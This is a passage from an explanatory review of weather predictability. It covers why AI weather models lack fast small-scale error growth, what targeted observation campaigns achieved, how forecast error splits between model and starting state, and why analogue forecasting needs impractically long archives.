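Developers train some AI models to produce ensembles with a realistic range of outcomes. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four of these models against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using the same date in June 2021. The spread grew realistically in weather patterns thousands of kilometres across. In patterns about 400 kilometres across, where small errors should grow quickly, NeuralGCM's spread began more than ten times too small and never caught up.

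The spread of the other three models, AIFS, GenCast and FourCastNet 3, was already saturated at that scale at the start, so the comparison could not show whether smaller errors would have grown fast enough. These models did not reproduce the movement of energy from small scales to larger ones that occurred in the physics-based ensemble over the five days. An ensemble can therefore have realistic spread without producing it in the right way.

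### Models that predict the past

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network on ERA5 to predict the previous day's weather instead of the next day's. By the usual 0.6 threshold, it could reconstruct the weather up to 6.5 days back, while an identical network trained to forecast was useful up to 9.1 days ahead.

Running the weather backwards should be practically impossible. Friction and mixing continually smooth out small differences in the air, much as a drop of ink spreads through water. In reverse, the equations sharpen those differences, so even the slightest error grows rapidly, and fastest at the smallest scales. Physics-based calculations run this way fail almost at once. A neural network that succeeds must have learned a system that is smoother than the real atmosphere and loses less information.

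Hassanzadeh and colleagues looked for the reason in Lorenz 96, a much simpler system with eight slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones, which represent small-scale processes. They trained 12 networks of the same design, half to forecast and half to predict the past. Some networks learned from the slow variables alone and others from all of them. Their time steps either matched those of the original calculation or were five or ten times longer.

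The networks with the least information behaved like AI weather models. They forecast the slow variables well, could predict the past, and amplified tiny errors no faster than large ones. The networks trained on every variable at the shortest time step behaved like the real equations. Tiny errors grew very quickly, and attempts to predict the past diverged. Their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate.

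The researchers conclude that coarse training data removes the fast growth of errors. A network trained on data too coarse to show individual storms can still learn their average effect on large weather systems. Because it does not simulate each storm, it avoids the errors that storms introduce. In the Lorenz 96 tests, the Lyapunov exponent of the slow variables in the network with the least information was about one-eighth of that in the true system. This may also help explain how AI models learned to forecast from a few decades of records, when one earlier estimate of the records needed was 10³⁰ years.

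Pangu-Weather allowed a similar test on real weather, because its developers trained four separate networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the step shrank from 24 hours to 1, the useful range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0, and tiny errors began to grow much as they do in ICON. (ECMWF's six-week system uses 24-hour steps for a related reason, to limit the build-up of errors.)

The drop to 2.0 days could also come from the error that every step adds, since the one-hour network takes 48 steps to reach day two and the 24-hour network takes only nine to reach day nine. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found that the one-hour network created more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains, and that its fastest error growth was not always in rainy areas. They therefore call the growth "butterfly-like" and do not claim that it is the real butterfly effect. The Lorenz 96 tests are stronger evidence,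 because networks that took the shortest steps but were not given the fast variables still mostly lacked the effect.

Selz and Craig also blame the training data, but for a different reason. The errors in a reanalysis are about a thousand times larger than their tiny disturbances, so the data contain no record of how such small differences grow. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that networks trained on a simulated climate also lacked the effect, even though their training data had no observation errors. Reanalysis errors are therefore not needed to explain why the effect is missing, though they would make it harder to learn.

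### Is the atmosphere more predictable, or only the models?

Vonich and Hakim think the atmosphere may be more predictable than the storm simulations imply. Their forecasts matched real weather, not a second run of the same model. They argue that if storms made large weather systems unpredictable within two weeks, no starting state should lead to a good forecast at four weeks. Errors from storms may therefore have little effect on large-scale weather, and if so, AI models lose nothing important by leaving them out. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also caution that an AI model isn't wrong just because it disagrees with a physics-based one, which has faults of its own.

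An optimiser can sometimes exploit quirks in a neural network, as when a tiny change to a photograph makes an image classifier mislabel it. Vonich and Hakim gave several reasons to doubt that this explains their result. Ten times as many rounds of optimisation brought almost no further improvement, and the average corrections formed physically sensible patterns. The starting state also contains only 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it had to match, so GraphCast must have captured much of how large-scale weather behaves.

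But a good fit to past weather does not show that anyone could have predicted it. Adjusting the starting conditions can make up for later disturbances, as in shadowing. An optimiser given the next 32 days of weather can therefore build the effects of later storms into the starting conditions, even if nothing measurable on the first day showed that those storms would form. GraphCast could then follow the real weather for four weeks, even though a second Earth with almost the same starting weather would have diverged from ours after two.

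The two sides also define the limit differently. Vonich and Hakim define it as the point at which adjusting the start no longer reduces the error. Most earlier studies use the point at which the error between twin runs stops growing. The horizon could therefore be long by the first definition and short by the second.

The evidence so far favours the view that the AI models are missing something about the real atmosphere. They can predict the past, which the real equations cannot do, their fast error growth comes from rounding, and GraphCast's best starting states lose most of their benefit when used in another model. None of this proves that the two-week limit found in storm simulations is correct.

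A simulation could test whether the hindsight result is evidence against that limit. Researchers could take a storm-resolving model with a known limit, such as Judt's, treat one run as the real weather, and optimise GraphCast's starting state against 32 days of that run. If GraphCast's forecasts again stayed useful for nearly four weeks, the method would have found a long horizon in a system known to have a short one, so the original result would not count against the two-week limit. If the forecasts failed after about two weeks, GraphCast's success with real weather would be good evidence that the atmosphere is more predictable than the simulation.

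A decisive test needs real forecasts whose starting states come only from past observations. If the atmosphere behaves like GraphCast, every tenfold cut in the starting error should add about 3.3 days. If the storm simulations are right, the first tenfold cut should add up to five days and the second almost nothing. To tell which is right, forecasters would need starting states well over ten times more accurate than today's, and Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone can find such states in real time.

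## How much do extra observations improve a weather forecast?

Extra observations usually improve a weather forecast only slightly, because forecasters already have so many. When aircraft take additional measurements in chosen places outside the tropics, the forecast error typically falls by less than 10%, which adds a few hours of lead time. Making the starting state accurate enough to forecast five days further ahead would take roughly a hundred times as much independent data.

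### Choosing where to measure

Errors grow quickly in some parts of the atmosphere and die away in others, so a few measurements in the right place could help more than many placed at random. Meteorologists call choosing where to measure in this way targeted observation. Richardson divides it into four steps in *The THORPEX Legacy*. Forecasters pick a dangerous or uncertain weather event, calculate where a more accurate starting state would most improve its forecast, choose from the available instruments, and deploy them.

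There are three main ways to do the calculation in the second step. One uses singular vectors, the patterns of error that grow most in a set time. Over a day or two, small errors approximately follow

e(t) = L e(0)

where e lists the error in every variable at every place and L is a matrix calculated from the forecast model. The leading singular vector is the starting error e(0) that makes |P L e(0)| / |e(0)| as large as possible, where P keeps only the error inside the region of interest. Forecasters then measure where this pattern is strongest.

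Adjoint sensitivity measures how much a small change in each starting value would alter a single forecast number, such as the pressure over a city. One backward calculation gives the sensitivity to every starting value. Vonich and Hakim used the same kind of gradient to optimise GraphCast's starting states. *The Global Atmospheric River Reconnaissance Program* (Ralph, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.7 between sensitivities from GraphCast and from physics-based models in more than 100 cases.

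In their basic form, these two methods measure only how errors grow. But a fast-growing error pattern does little harm where the starting state is already known accurately. Ensemble methods also account for present uncertainty. The ensemble transform Kalman filter, which was used to guide US winter flights, uses the spread of existing forecasts to estimate how errors over the ocean relate to later errors over land. Forecasters can then predict how much the data from each possible flight path would reduce the forecast's uncertainty.

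### Lorenz and Emanuel's 40-site test

Lorenz and Emanuel (1998), in *Optimal Sites for Supplementary Weather Observations*, compared these strategies in a toy model with 40 sites around a circle of latitude. The value X at site j follows

dXⱼ/dt = (Xⱼ₊₁ − Xⱼ₋₂)Xⱼ₋₁ − Xⱼ + F

with F = 8, and small errors double every 2.1 days. Twenty sites were land, with an observation every six hours, and twenty were ocean, with none. Each strategy could add one ocean observation every six hours. To imitate model error, the forecasts used a value of F that was 5% too low.

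The best strategy was to add an observation at the ocean site where the starting state was most uncertain. To find that site, Lorenz and Emanuel repeated the data assimilation 15 times with different random errors in the observations, and chose the place where the results disagreed most. After three days, the average forecast error over land was 1.29 units, compared with 2.03 when they chose the site at random. By day ten the errors were 4.05 and 4.48, so most of the relative advantage had gone.

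When Lorenz and Emanuel used adjoint targeting to measure the site that most affected the west coast seven days later, the forecasts were no better than with randomly chosen sites. A three-day version also did badly because it repeatedly selected the same few sites, where earlier measurements had already corrected most of the error. They warned that the ranking of methods might differ in the real atmosphere, where storms can develop explosively and repeated measurements in one place might remain useful.

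Another experiment dropped the routine observations and used only targeted ones. Increasing the number of targeted observations from two to three every six hours cut the error in the starting state from 2.59 to 0.42. Increasing it from four to five cut the error only from 0.27 to 0.23, close to the observations' own error of 0.2.

### How to value an observation

Nobody knows the true state of the real atmosphere, so researchers can't use it to check whether an observation helped. The most direct test is to run the whole forecasting system twice over the same weeks, once with the observation and once without, and compare the forecasts with what happened. This takes a lot of computing, and it needs many cases because the differences are small.

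The other method estimates each observation's share of the error reduction from a single run. Let dᵢ be the difference between observation i and the short forecast that the assimilation started from, and let sᵢ be the sensitivity of the next day's forecast error to that observation. The total change in forecast error is then approximately

δJ ≈ Σ dᵢsᵢ

where a negative term means that the observation helped. Forecasters can add up the terms for all buoys or all aircraft, for example. A 2010 comparison of three forecasting systems, cited by Hamill, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Targeted Winter Storm Reconnaissance Dropwindsonde Data*, found that only a small majority of observations improve the 24-hour forecast. Much of the benefit came from large numbers of observations that each helped a little.

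The two methods can give different results. The estimated share describes what an observation contributed, usually to a one-day forecast, when all the others were also used. In a withholding test, the remaining observations can make up for the missing one. A type of instrument can therefore have a large share of the error reduction even though forecasts would be only slightly worse without it.

### What the flights achieved

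Two early field campaigns, FASTEX over the Atlantic in 1997 and NORPEX over the Pacific in 1998, sent aircraft to sensitive areas ahead of winter storms. *The value of targeted observations* (Buizza, 2007) reports that the extra data from these and later campaigns improved forecasts in most cases, but only slightly on average. At best, the data cut errors in quantities such as surface pressure by 10 to 15%. The campaigns covered few cases, and aircraft often sampled only part of the calculated target area.

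According to Richardson, an Atlantic campaign in late 2003 collected extra data in 21 cases, including measurements from 277 dropsondes (instruments that measure the air as they fall from an aircraft) and 23,000 reports from airliners. Twice as many forecasts improved as got worse. But the aircraft flew two or three days after forecasters had chosen a case, and by then much of the uncertainty had often disappeared.

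The United States made its Winter Storm Reconnaissance flights routine in 2001, after promising trials. Hamill and colleagues tested them by rerunning ECMWF's forecasts, up to five days ahead, without any of the 776 dropsondes from the 98 cases in the 2011 season. The dropsondes made no statistically significant difference, even in the regions they were supposed to help. Cases that forecasters had given high priority seemed to benefit no more than the rest. Fuel alone typically cost tens of thousands of dollars for a flight into the central Pacific, so the team suggested taking more frequent satellite images of sensitive areas instead.

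*A Review of Targeted Observations* (Majumdar, 2016) concludes that targeted observations typically reduced forecast errors outside the tropics by less than 10% on average. They helped more reliably with tropical cyclones, usually improving forecasts of the storm's track.

The largest current programme, Atmospheric River Reconnaissance, studies the long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to the US west coast. CW3E (2025), the San Diego research centre that leads it, reports a test that withheld dropsonde data from ECMWF's system for the 2023 and 2024 seasons. The dropsondes improved rain forecasts for California one to one and a half days ahead and, more clearly, three to four days ahead. The US weather agency NOAA found that the data improved its own rain forecasts for the western states by about 2 to 3% in 2024. In the 2026 season, the data reduced errors in the forecast amount of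 moisture reaching the coast by roughly 4 to 7%.

The average effect on ECMWF's forecasts was much smaller. In *Drifting buoys data denial studies and impact of field campaign data*, Lindskog, Lavers and colleagues (2026) withheld all dropsondes and some other campaign data from December 2025 to February 2026. Average scores did not clearly worsen, apart from a minor loss at short range in the Northern Hemisphere. Withholding drifting ocean buoys, which report surface pressure, clearly made forecasts worse.

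These results are compatible because NOAA scored the coast that the flights were meant to help, while Lindskog and colleagues averaged over much larger areas. That difference in area can't explain why Hamill's team found no benefit in its target regions. One possible reason is that the 2011 flights dropped too few instruments, about 8 per case, whereas the atmospheric river flights in early 2026 dropped about 24 each.

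Ralph's team now hopes to improve forecasts 8 to 14 days ahead. In a 30-day trial in January and February 2026, the team and partner campaigns released 1,131 dropsondes and about 800 extra weather balloons. The withholding test by Lindskog and colleagues covered the same month and all of the dropsondes, so its neutral result is a discouraging sign for second-week forecasts, although the test did not cover most of the balloons.

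### Why the same data can be worth seven times less

Buizza's team measured how much the value of an observation depends on which other observations are available. They ran ECMWF's system for about 180 days in winter and summer with different sets of observations over the ocean. They used singular vectors to pick a new target area every 12 hours and compared it with a random area of the same size. The table gives the winter error in two-day forecasts of the height of the 500-hectopascal level over North America.

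| Observations used over the North Pacific | Forecast error (metres) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Random area only | 23.2 |
| Target area only | 19.9 |
| All except the target area | 18.1 |
| All except the random area | 17.1 |
| All | 17.0 |

Observations in the target area reduced the error by 7.6 metres and added 13.5 hours of lead time when there were no other data over the ocean, but by only 1.1 metres and 2 hours when all the other data were present. The targeting worked, since observations in the target area helped more than those in a random area in both cases. Even the complete set of Pacific observations added only 19 hours of lead time.

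Extra observations add little because they overlap with information the forecast already has. A satellite may already have measured the same air, and winds carry information from well-observed regions into poorly observed ones. Weissmann and Langland (2011) found that wind measurements from an airborne laser contributed about twice as much in a US Navy system as in ECMWF's, probably because the Navy system used fewer satellite observations.

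Better data assimilation also reduces the value of extra data, because it extracts more from existing observations. Buizza's team found that removing ocean observations worsened forecasts more with an older assimilation method than with a newer one. Forecasters can therefore gain lead time without new instruments. Lorenz and Emanuel's toy forecasting system at first replaced its previous estimate with each new observation. When they blended the two instead, errors typically took about a day longer to reach a given size.

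Observations can matter much more in some weather situations than they do on average. Removing the target area's data raised the average two-day forecast error over Europe by about 3% over a whole season, but by as much as 13% over one eight-day period when tropical cyclones turned into mid-latitude storms over the Atlantic. Buizza's team therefore recommended targeting such situations continuously.

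### Two unplanned tests

The pandemic removed a large part of the weather observing system in 2020. Ingleby (2021), in *Aircraft data, Covid-19 and global weather forecasting*, says that airliners' routine reports of wind and temperature fell by about 75% between mid-March and mid-April. Chen (2020), in *COVID-19 Pandemic Imperils Weather Forecast*, found that forecasts that spring were much worse than those from 2017 to 2019 over regions with busy air traffic. Forecasts were also worse over remote regions, perhaps because errors had spread there or because the weather was harder to predict.

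*The impact of COVID-19 on weather forecasts* (Ingleby, Candy and colleagues, 2021) reports no obvious loss of accuracy in 2020. Satellites kept working, other new observations helped, and predictability varies from year to year. Withholding aircraft data in tests reduced accuracy most at short range and at altitudes of 10 to 12 kilometres, where airliners cruise. These tests are better evidence than Chen's comparison because they use the same weather for both sets of forecasts.

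In 2025, staff cuts reduced US weather balloon launches by about 10%. ABC News' *Experts say US weather forecasts will worsen as DOGE cuts balloon launches* quotes former heads of NOAA who stressed the balloons' importance. Mass (2025), in *Will Fewer Balloon Weather Observations Mean Reduced Forecast Skill?*, expected very little effect, because balloons now supply a much smaller part of the data than they used to. ECMWF reports that its forecasts improved more in 2025 than in any year for over a decade, thanks to upgrades to its system. This rules out a large global loss of forecast skill, but the forecasts might have improved more without the cuts.

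The losses may have grown since then. In June 2026, thinc.blog's *Project 2025 Cuts Cripple Weather Forecasts as Extremes Become Critical* relayed a meteorologist's claim that nearly half of the morning balloons in the mainland United States were missing. Some may just have launched later, since Bridge Michigan reports that some stations launch outside the usual hours. Only a test that withholds balloon data from a forecast could show how much the missing balloons matter.

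### What a tenfold better start would take

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of how precisely the starting state is known, so even a tenfold gain in precision would add at most about five days, as Zhang and colleagues found.

A formula from Lorenz and Emanuel shows what this requires of the observations. Suppose errors grow by a factor a between one round of observations and the next. If the forecaster weights the new observations and the previous forecast in the best way, the error f in the starting state settles at

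f = e √(1 − 1/a²)

where e is the error of the observations. With a two-day doubling time and observations every six hours, a is 1.09 and f is 0.40e. As long as a stays the same, f is proportional to e, so a tenfold better starting state needs observations that are ten times more accurate everywhere. Averaging N independent measurements reduces random error by a factor of √N, so the alternative is 100 times as many observations of today's quality. By the same reasoning, if forecast errors double every 1.5 days, each extra day of forecast takes about 2.5 times as many observations as the day before.

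The number of observations needed is probably higher. Observations are not fully independent, since one satellite instrument can make the same error in thousands of readings. Small errors also grow faster than large ones in the storm simulations. If small errors doubled every six hours, a would be 2 and f would be 0.87e, and the same tenfold improvement would take about 470 times as many observations.

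Between 1995 and 2005, better observations, data assimilation and models together cut the error in ECMWF's two-day forecasts over North America from about 25 metres to 16. If the error in the starting conditions shrank at the same rate, a tenfold reduction would take about 50 years.

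## How much forecast error comes from the model?

Better observations improve the starting state but don't correct errors in the model's rules. Errors in the starting state now seem to limit forecasts of large mid-latitude weather systems more than errors in the model do. Craig and Selz estimate that a perfect model would extend ECMWF's forecasts by about 1.5 days, and that a nearly perfect starting state would then add another 4.5 days. The split is uncertain because the two kinds of error can hide each other.

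### Lorenz's two curves

Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, found a way to separate the two errors without running new simulations. ECMWF made a ten-day forecast every day, so ten forecasts made on different days covered each date. Lorenz took 100 days of these forecasts from the winter of 1980–81 and compared the height of the 500-hectopascal level in two ways.

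The first comparison is between each forecast and the weather that followed. It gives the actual error, which comes from both the model and the starting state. The second is between two forecasts for the same day, started one day apart. Yesterday's forecast for today differs slightly from today's observed state, and the same model runs forward from both. The growth of that difference shows how fast the model amplifies an error of that size.

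With a perfect model, actual errors would grow at the same rate as these differences, but in 1981 the errors grew about twice as fast. The gap between the two curves therefore measures how much forecasters could gain from a better model even if their one-day forecasts didn't improve.

Lorenz fitted the differences with

dE/dt = aE − bE²

where E is the error, a is the growth rate of small errors and b makes the growth level off. The fit gave a doubling time of 2.4 days and saturation at about 110 metres. After simple statistical corrections to the model, he estimated that ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time. Halving the one-day error would add another two days.

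This assumes that the model amplifies errors at the right rate. Lorenz warned that more realistic models might amplify them faster. The lower curve would then rise towards the upper one, leaving forecasters less room to improve.

*Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction* (Simmons and Hollingsworth, 2001) compares Northern Hemisphere forecasts from the winters of 1981 and 2001. Forecast errors fell by about 60% at day one but only 25% at day ten, partly because the improved model amplified small errors faster. In the eight winters up to 2001, the two error curves reached 60 metres only 12 to 24 hours apart.

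The gap understates how much error the model causes. The lower curve starts from the error of a one-day forecast, which already includes a day of model error, and any error that two forecasts share cancels out. The 500-hectopascal height is also one of the easier quantities to forecast. Magnusson (2026), in *Perspective Paper on Lorenz (1982)*, applies the method to recent forecasts and finds that considerable errors remain near the surface.

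### Better models or better starting data?

Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, used Lorenz's method to explain 30 years of progress. They also examined forecasts from the ERA-Interim reanalysis, in which the model and the data assimilation stay fixed and only the observations change. Improvements to the model reduced error the most. Better starting states also helped a lot around 2000, and extra observations helped less. The ERA-Interim forecasts all come from the satellite era, so they can't be used to measure how much the first weather satellites helped.

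The timing matches a change at ECMWF, which in November 1997 introduced a form of data assimilation that fits the model to observations spread over several hours. According to Simmons and Hollingsworth, one-day errors then fell over four years by almost a third in the Northern Hemisphere and almost half in the Southern, mainly because of this and later upgrades.

Bednář and Kantz (2024), in *Analysis of model error in forecast errors of extended atmospheric Lorenz 05*, estimated how much the model had improved, using error data that Magnusson and Källén calculated. They fitted the error-growth equation that Zhang and colleagues used for the two-week limit, but took β to be the new error that the model adds each day. Between 1987 and 2011, β fell from 5.6 to 3.4 metres a day, a drop of 40%.

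In Zhang's experiments, which had no model error, β stood for error from storms. A good fit therefore can't show where the new error comes from. *Interpreting Forecast Error Growth and Saturation Curves* (2015) warns that dividing error curves this way can lead to wrong conclusions. Bednář and Kantz try to separate model error from storm error by comparing growth rates from different fits, so their 40% estimate depends on the method.

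The categories also overlap, because a better model improves the short forecast used in data assimilation and so produces a better starting state too.

### Does model error dominate the first three days?

Orrell, Smith and colleagues (2001), in *Model error in weather forecasting*, argued that the model, rather than chaos, causes most of the forecast error in the first three days. They repeatedly reset ECMWF's model to the observed weather, ran it for 6 or 24 hours, and measured how far it strayed before chaos had much effect. They added these errors as vectors and called the total the drift.

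For three days, the drift was almost equal to the error of an ordinary forecast, measured by the energy of wind and temperature errors at all levels. If chaos caused most of the forecast error, the drift would have been much smaller, because every restart removes the error that has built up.

The shape of the curve also seemed to point to the model. The errors of successive days had almost unrelated directions, like the steps of a random walk, so the drift after n days was roughly

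d(n) ≈ 315 √n

in the units of the study. This gives 315 after one day and about 546 after three, and a slight tendency for one day's error to resemble the last raises the second figure by about 5%. Growth of this kind slows down with time, whereas chaos makes small errors grow faster and faster. Orrell's team expected chaos to contribute as much as the model only after about five days.

The main weakness is that each restart used ECMWF's estimate of the weather, not the true weather. Some errors in that estimate grow unusually fast in the first hours. Every restart introduces new errors of this kind, and their growth adds to the drift even though it isn't model error. Bednář and Kantz found that the drift matches the early growth of model error well in toy systems, but there they could restart from the exact true state.

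Simmons and Hollingsworth also found that differences between successive ECMWF forecasts grew rapidly early on. Both forecasts use the same model, so this growth can be explained without model error. Simmons and Hollingsworth suggested that the data assimilation was failing to correct the fastest-growing error patterns. Orrell and colleagues acknowledged that a perfect model with a wrong starting state could produce a similar curve. Their result also depended on how they measured error. For the height of the 500-hectopascal level, model error dominated for only about a day.

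Later experiments show that errors in the starting conditions can cause most of the forecast error at longer range. Zhang's simulations had no model error, but with today's uncertainty about starting conditions, they lost useful skill about as soon as ECMWF's real forecasts. Privé and colleagues also removed model error, in a simulated observing system, and found that observation errors substantially degraded medium-range forecasts. Neither result establishes how much error comes from the model in the first three days, but Orrell's team probably attributed too much to it.

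### Can a wrong start correct a wrong model?

Orrell's team proposed a stricter test based on shadowing. A model shadows the weather if at least one of its paths stays within a chosen distance of the observed one. The earlier form of shadowing concerned rounding errors in a model with the right equations, but a weather model's equations are wrong, so it may have no path that stays close enough.

If a model moves every storm 100 kilometres a day too far east, a forecast from the correct position is wrong by 200 kilometres after two days. If the forecaster instead starts the storm 100 kilometres too far west, the error is zero after one day and 100 kilometres to the east after two. The wrong start halves the largest error. No other start does better, because the model still drifts 200 kilometres in two days, and that drift can't fit within a tolerance of less than 100 kilometres on either side.

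Orrell and colleagues derived an approximate general rule of the same form:

r ≥ d/2

where d is the drift over some period and r is the smallest distance within which the model can be expected to shadow for that long. They illustrated the failure with Lorenz's three equations, using r = 28.0 in the true system and 28.1 in the model (this r is Lorenz's heating constant). They began with 500 starting points within 0.01 of the true one. By time 0.08, roughly a tenth of one circuit of the attractor, the whole cloud had drifted away and none of its points was still within 0.01 of the truth.

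They then treated a detailed version of ECMWF's model as the truth and tested whether coarser versions could follow it. An optimiser searched for the starting state that gave each coarser version the smallest error after two days. With the best starting states it found, the error was 114 units in the coarsest version and 82 in the next, compared with about 45 for the usual uncertainty in a starting state. An ensemble of 50 different starting states cancelled no more of the coarsest version's error. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with real weather because the truth was known, although it concerns models much coarser than today's.

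For the operational model, the rule gave a shadowing time of only about four hours at a tolerance of 45 units. The estimate uses the same disputed drift, so the true time could be longer. Shadowing times are also much longer at looser tolerances, which is how GraphCast could follow recorded weather for weeks.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, show that adjusting the model can reduce forecast error almost as much as adjusting the starting state. For 36 dates in 2017, they fitted GraphCast's ten-day forecasts to the weather that followed. Adjusting only the starting state cut the squared error by 79%. Slightly adjusting the network's internal numbers instead, separately for each date, cut it by 76%. Doing both cut it by 80%, so the fit doesn't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

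Their earlier corrected starting states had improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts far less than GraphCast's, so they used Pangu-Weather as a check. In each round, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. If it improved only GraphCast's, they adjusted GraphCast's network instead. The table shows the average reduction in the typical error of the 500-hectopascal height.

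| Correction | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state, without referee | 79% | 14% |
| Starting state, with referee | 31% | 21% |
| Starting state with referee, plus adjusted network | 75% | not applicable |

Much of the original correction to the starting state therefore seems to have compensated for GraphCast's faults. But the adjusted network did not fix those faults in general. With the uncorrected starting state, it improved forecasts by 7% on the first day but made them 9% worse by the fifth. The two models could also share errors that the check would miss.

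When Vonich and Hakim allowed a different network adjustment for each day of the forecast, the squared error fell by 87%. They could not tell how much of the reduction was real correction and how much was overfitting (matching the particular record rather than the atmosphere's behaviour). They now say this casts doubt on their earlier reading of the four-week result as evidence that the atmosphere is more predictable than expected.

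### Do slightly wrong equations ruin probabilities too?

Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley, Hailiang Du and Leonard Smith argued in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014) that an ensemble cannot give reliable probabilities if the equations are even slightly wrong. They imagine a demon with unlimited computing power who knows the laws and the starting state exactly, and two apprentices with the same computing power. The senior apprentice knows the laws but not the exact starting state, and can still give reliable probabilities. The freshman knows neither exactly and gives misleading probabilities.

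Their example is a population of fish in a pond, scaled to a number x between 0 and 1. The freshman uses the logistic map, while the true rule is slightly different. With u = x(1 − x), the two rules are

freshman: x → 4u

truth: x → 3.92u + 0.32u²

The results of a single step never differ by more than 0.005. Suppose both apprentices know the starting population, 0.3, to within 0.0001. After eight steps, the freshman's ensemble runs from about 0.42 to 0.48, while the true population lies between about 0.32 and 0.37, so the freshman would confidently bet against the true outcome.

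The example depends on knowing the start much better than the equations. If the apprentices knew the starting population only to within 0.001, the freshman's ensemble would cover about half the range after eight steps and would include the true value. A forecaster who suspects the model can also widen the ensemble by varying the equations, and can use past forecasts to check whether it is wide enough. The argument has more force for a detailed climate projection for 2080 than for weather forecasts, because weather forecasters get such a check every day and climate forecasters looking that far ahead do not.

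Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in *The Adventures of Climate Science in the Sweet Land of Idle Arguments* (2016) that the case against climate models is an argument by analogy, and that many climate models differ from the fish pond in ways that weaken it. One important difference is that the freshman forecasts the population at a particular step, while climate scientists mostly want to know long-run averages and how they respond to a change such as more carbon dioxide.

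In the fish pond example, the two rules produce, over many steps, population distributions that differ by only a percent or two. An error that ruins the forecast for step eight barely affects the long-run statistics.

A small error in a model's parameters can change even the long-run pattern it predicts. In the logistic map, x → rx(1 − x), the population x varies chaotically at r = 3.82 but settles into a repeating cycle of three values at r = 3.83. A modeller who used 3.82 when the true value was 3.83 would therefore predict chaos instead of a cycle.

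Some researchers argue that such sensitivity is common and call it the "hawkmoth effect", by analogy with the butterfly effect. They cite theorems showing that many systems lack structural stability, which means that an arbitrarily small change to the equations can alter the overall arrangement of a system's paths. Lukas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Winsberg objected in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2019) that these theorems don't support the conclusion, because they don't establish how much a forecast would change, how soon, or whether the errors that modellers actually make would have this effect.

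The fish pond proves that a slight error in a nonlinear model can make its probabilities useless. The argument therefore fails only in its general premise, that this happens in almost any nonlinear model. The fish pond also shows that perturbing the starting state alone isn't enough to make probabilities reliable. Orrell's 50 coarse forecasts had the same problem, as none of them cancelled the model's error.

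### How much error could greater intelligence remove?

Better theory can reduce model error without new instruments. In *Model error in weather and climate forecasting*, Allen, Kettleborough and Stainforth distinguish flaws that remain because observations or understanding are incomplete from flaws built into a model's structure. A more intelligent forecaster could correct many of the first kind and replace a poor structure with a better one. But any model that leaves out small eddies has to estimate their effects, and no theory can supply the exact state of eddies that nobody measured.

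For large-scale weather in the middle latitudes, the gain from perfecting the model is probably small. The estimated gain of 1.5 days is for ECMWF's physics-based model, and AI models may already have achieved much of that, since the best are roughly a day ahead of it. There may be more to gain near the surface, where Magnusson finds considerable errors.

Greater intelligence could also reduce the starting error, some of which comes from poor use of existing observations. Craig and Selz see the most potential for improvement in data assimilation. Nobody has established how much unused information about the starting state today's observations contain, so it is unknown how much of the remaining 4.5 days could be gained without new measurements.

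## Can past records replace the equations?

Past records can replace the equations when a system has only a few independent ways to vary, or when a learning method can find a rule that also holds for states outside the record. Copying what followed a similar past state doesn't work for the whole atmosphere, because no archive is long enough to contain a close match. Learned rules need far less data, but their forecast errors grow as fast as those of other methods.

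### Looking for the same weather twice

The simplest way to forecast without equations is to find a past state that closely resembles the present one, called an analogue, and predict that what followed it will happen again. According to *The prediction of future from the past* (2012), weather forecasters worked roughly like this until the First World War, relying on their memory of similar weather maps. Lewis Fry Richardson, who wanted to calculate the weather from equations, objected that the atmosphere never repeats itself closely enough.

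In 1969, Lorenz searched for analogues as he tried to estimate how fast real atmospheric errors grow. *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances* (Platzer, Yiou and colleagues, 2021) describes his archive, which held the heights of three pressure levels at about 1,000 points across the Northern Hemisphere, twice a day for five years. Lorenz reported "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones".

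*An Analytic Study of the Predictability of the Flow in a Dish-Pan* (Dockery, 1972), a thesis that Lorenz supervised, describes how Lorenz compared maps from different years but within a month of the same date. This gave over 400,000 pairs. Even the most similar pair differed by more than half as much as an average pair. Lorenz estimated that finding a pair with exactly half the average difference would take 140 years of records.

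Dockery tried the same search in a laboratory. A rotating dish of water, heated at the rim and cooled at the centre, develops a jet and travelling waves much like those of the atmosphere. Dockery measured the flow in 100 photographs of the surface and again found no truly good match. Because the dish is round, any photograph can be turned to line up better with another, but this did not produce a truly good match either.

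### How long is the wait for a match?

If a system spends a fraction p of its time within a distance δ of its present state, about pM of the M snapshots in an archive will match that state. The average gap between matches is therefore M/(pM), or 1/p, snapshots. This is Kac's lemma, which Mark Kac proved in 1947.

The fraction p depends on the shape of the attractor. If the states lie along a line of length L, about δ/L of them fall within δ of a given point. If they fill a square, the fraction is (δ/L)². In general it is (δ/L)^D, where D is the attractor's dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the state can vary. The average wait, in snapshots, is therefore

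N ≈ (L/δ)^D

D can be fractional. It is about 2.05 for Lorenz's three equations, because their attractor is a stack of nearly flat surfaces.

A match at distance δ is equivalent to a starting error of δ, so this result can go into the horizon formula. An archive of N snapshots typically has a best match at δ ≈ L/N^(1/D). If the forecaster tolerates errors as large as L, the horizon is

T ≈ ln N / (λD)

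Each extra Lyapunov time of forecast then requires e^D times as much data.

| Dimension D | Snapshots for a match within 10% of L | Snapshots for a match within 1% | Extra data per added Lyapunov time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 2.7-fold |
| 2.05 | 112 | 12,600 | 7.8-fold |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10 billion | 148-fold |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 10⁴⁰ | 485-million-fold |

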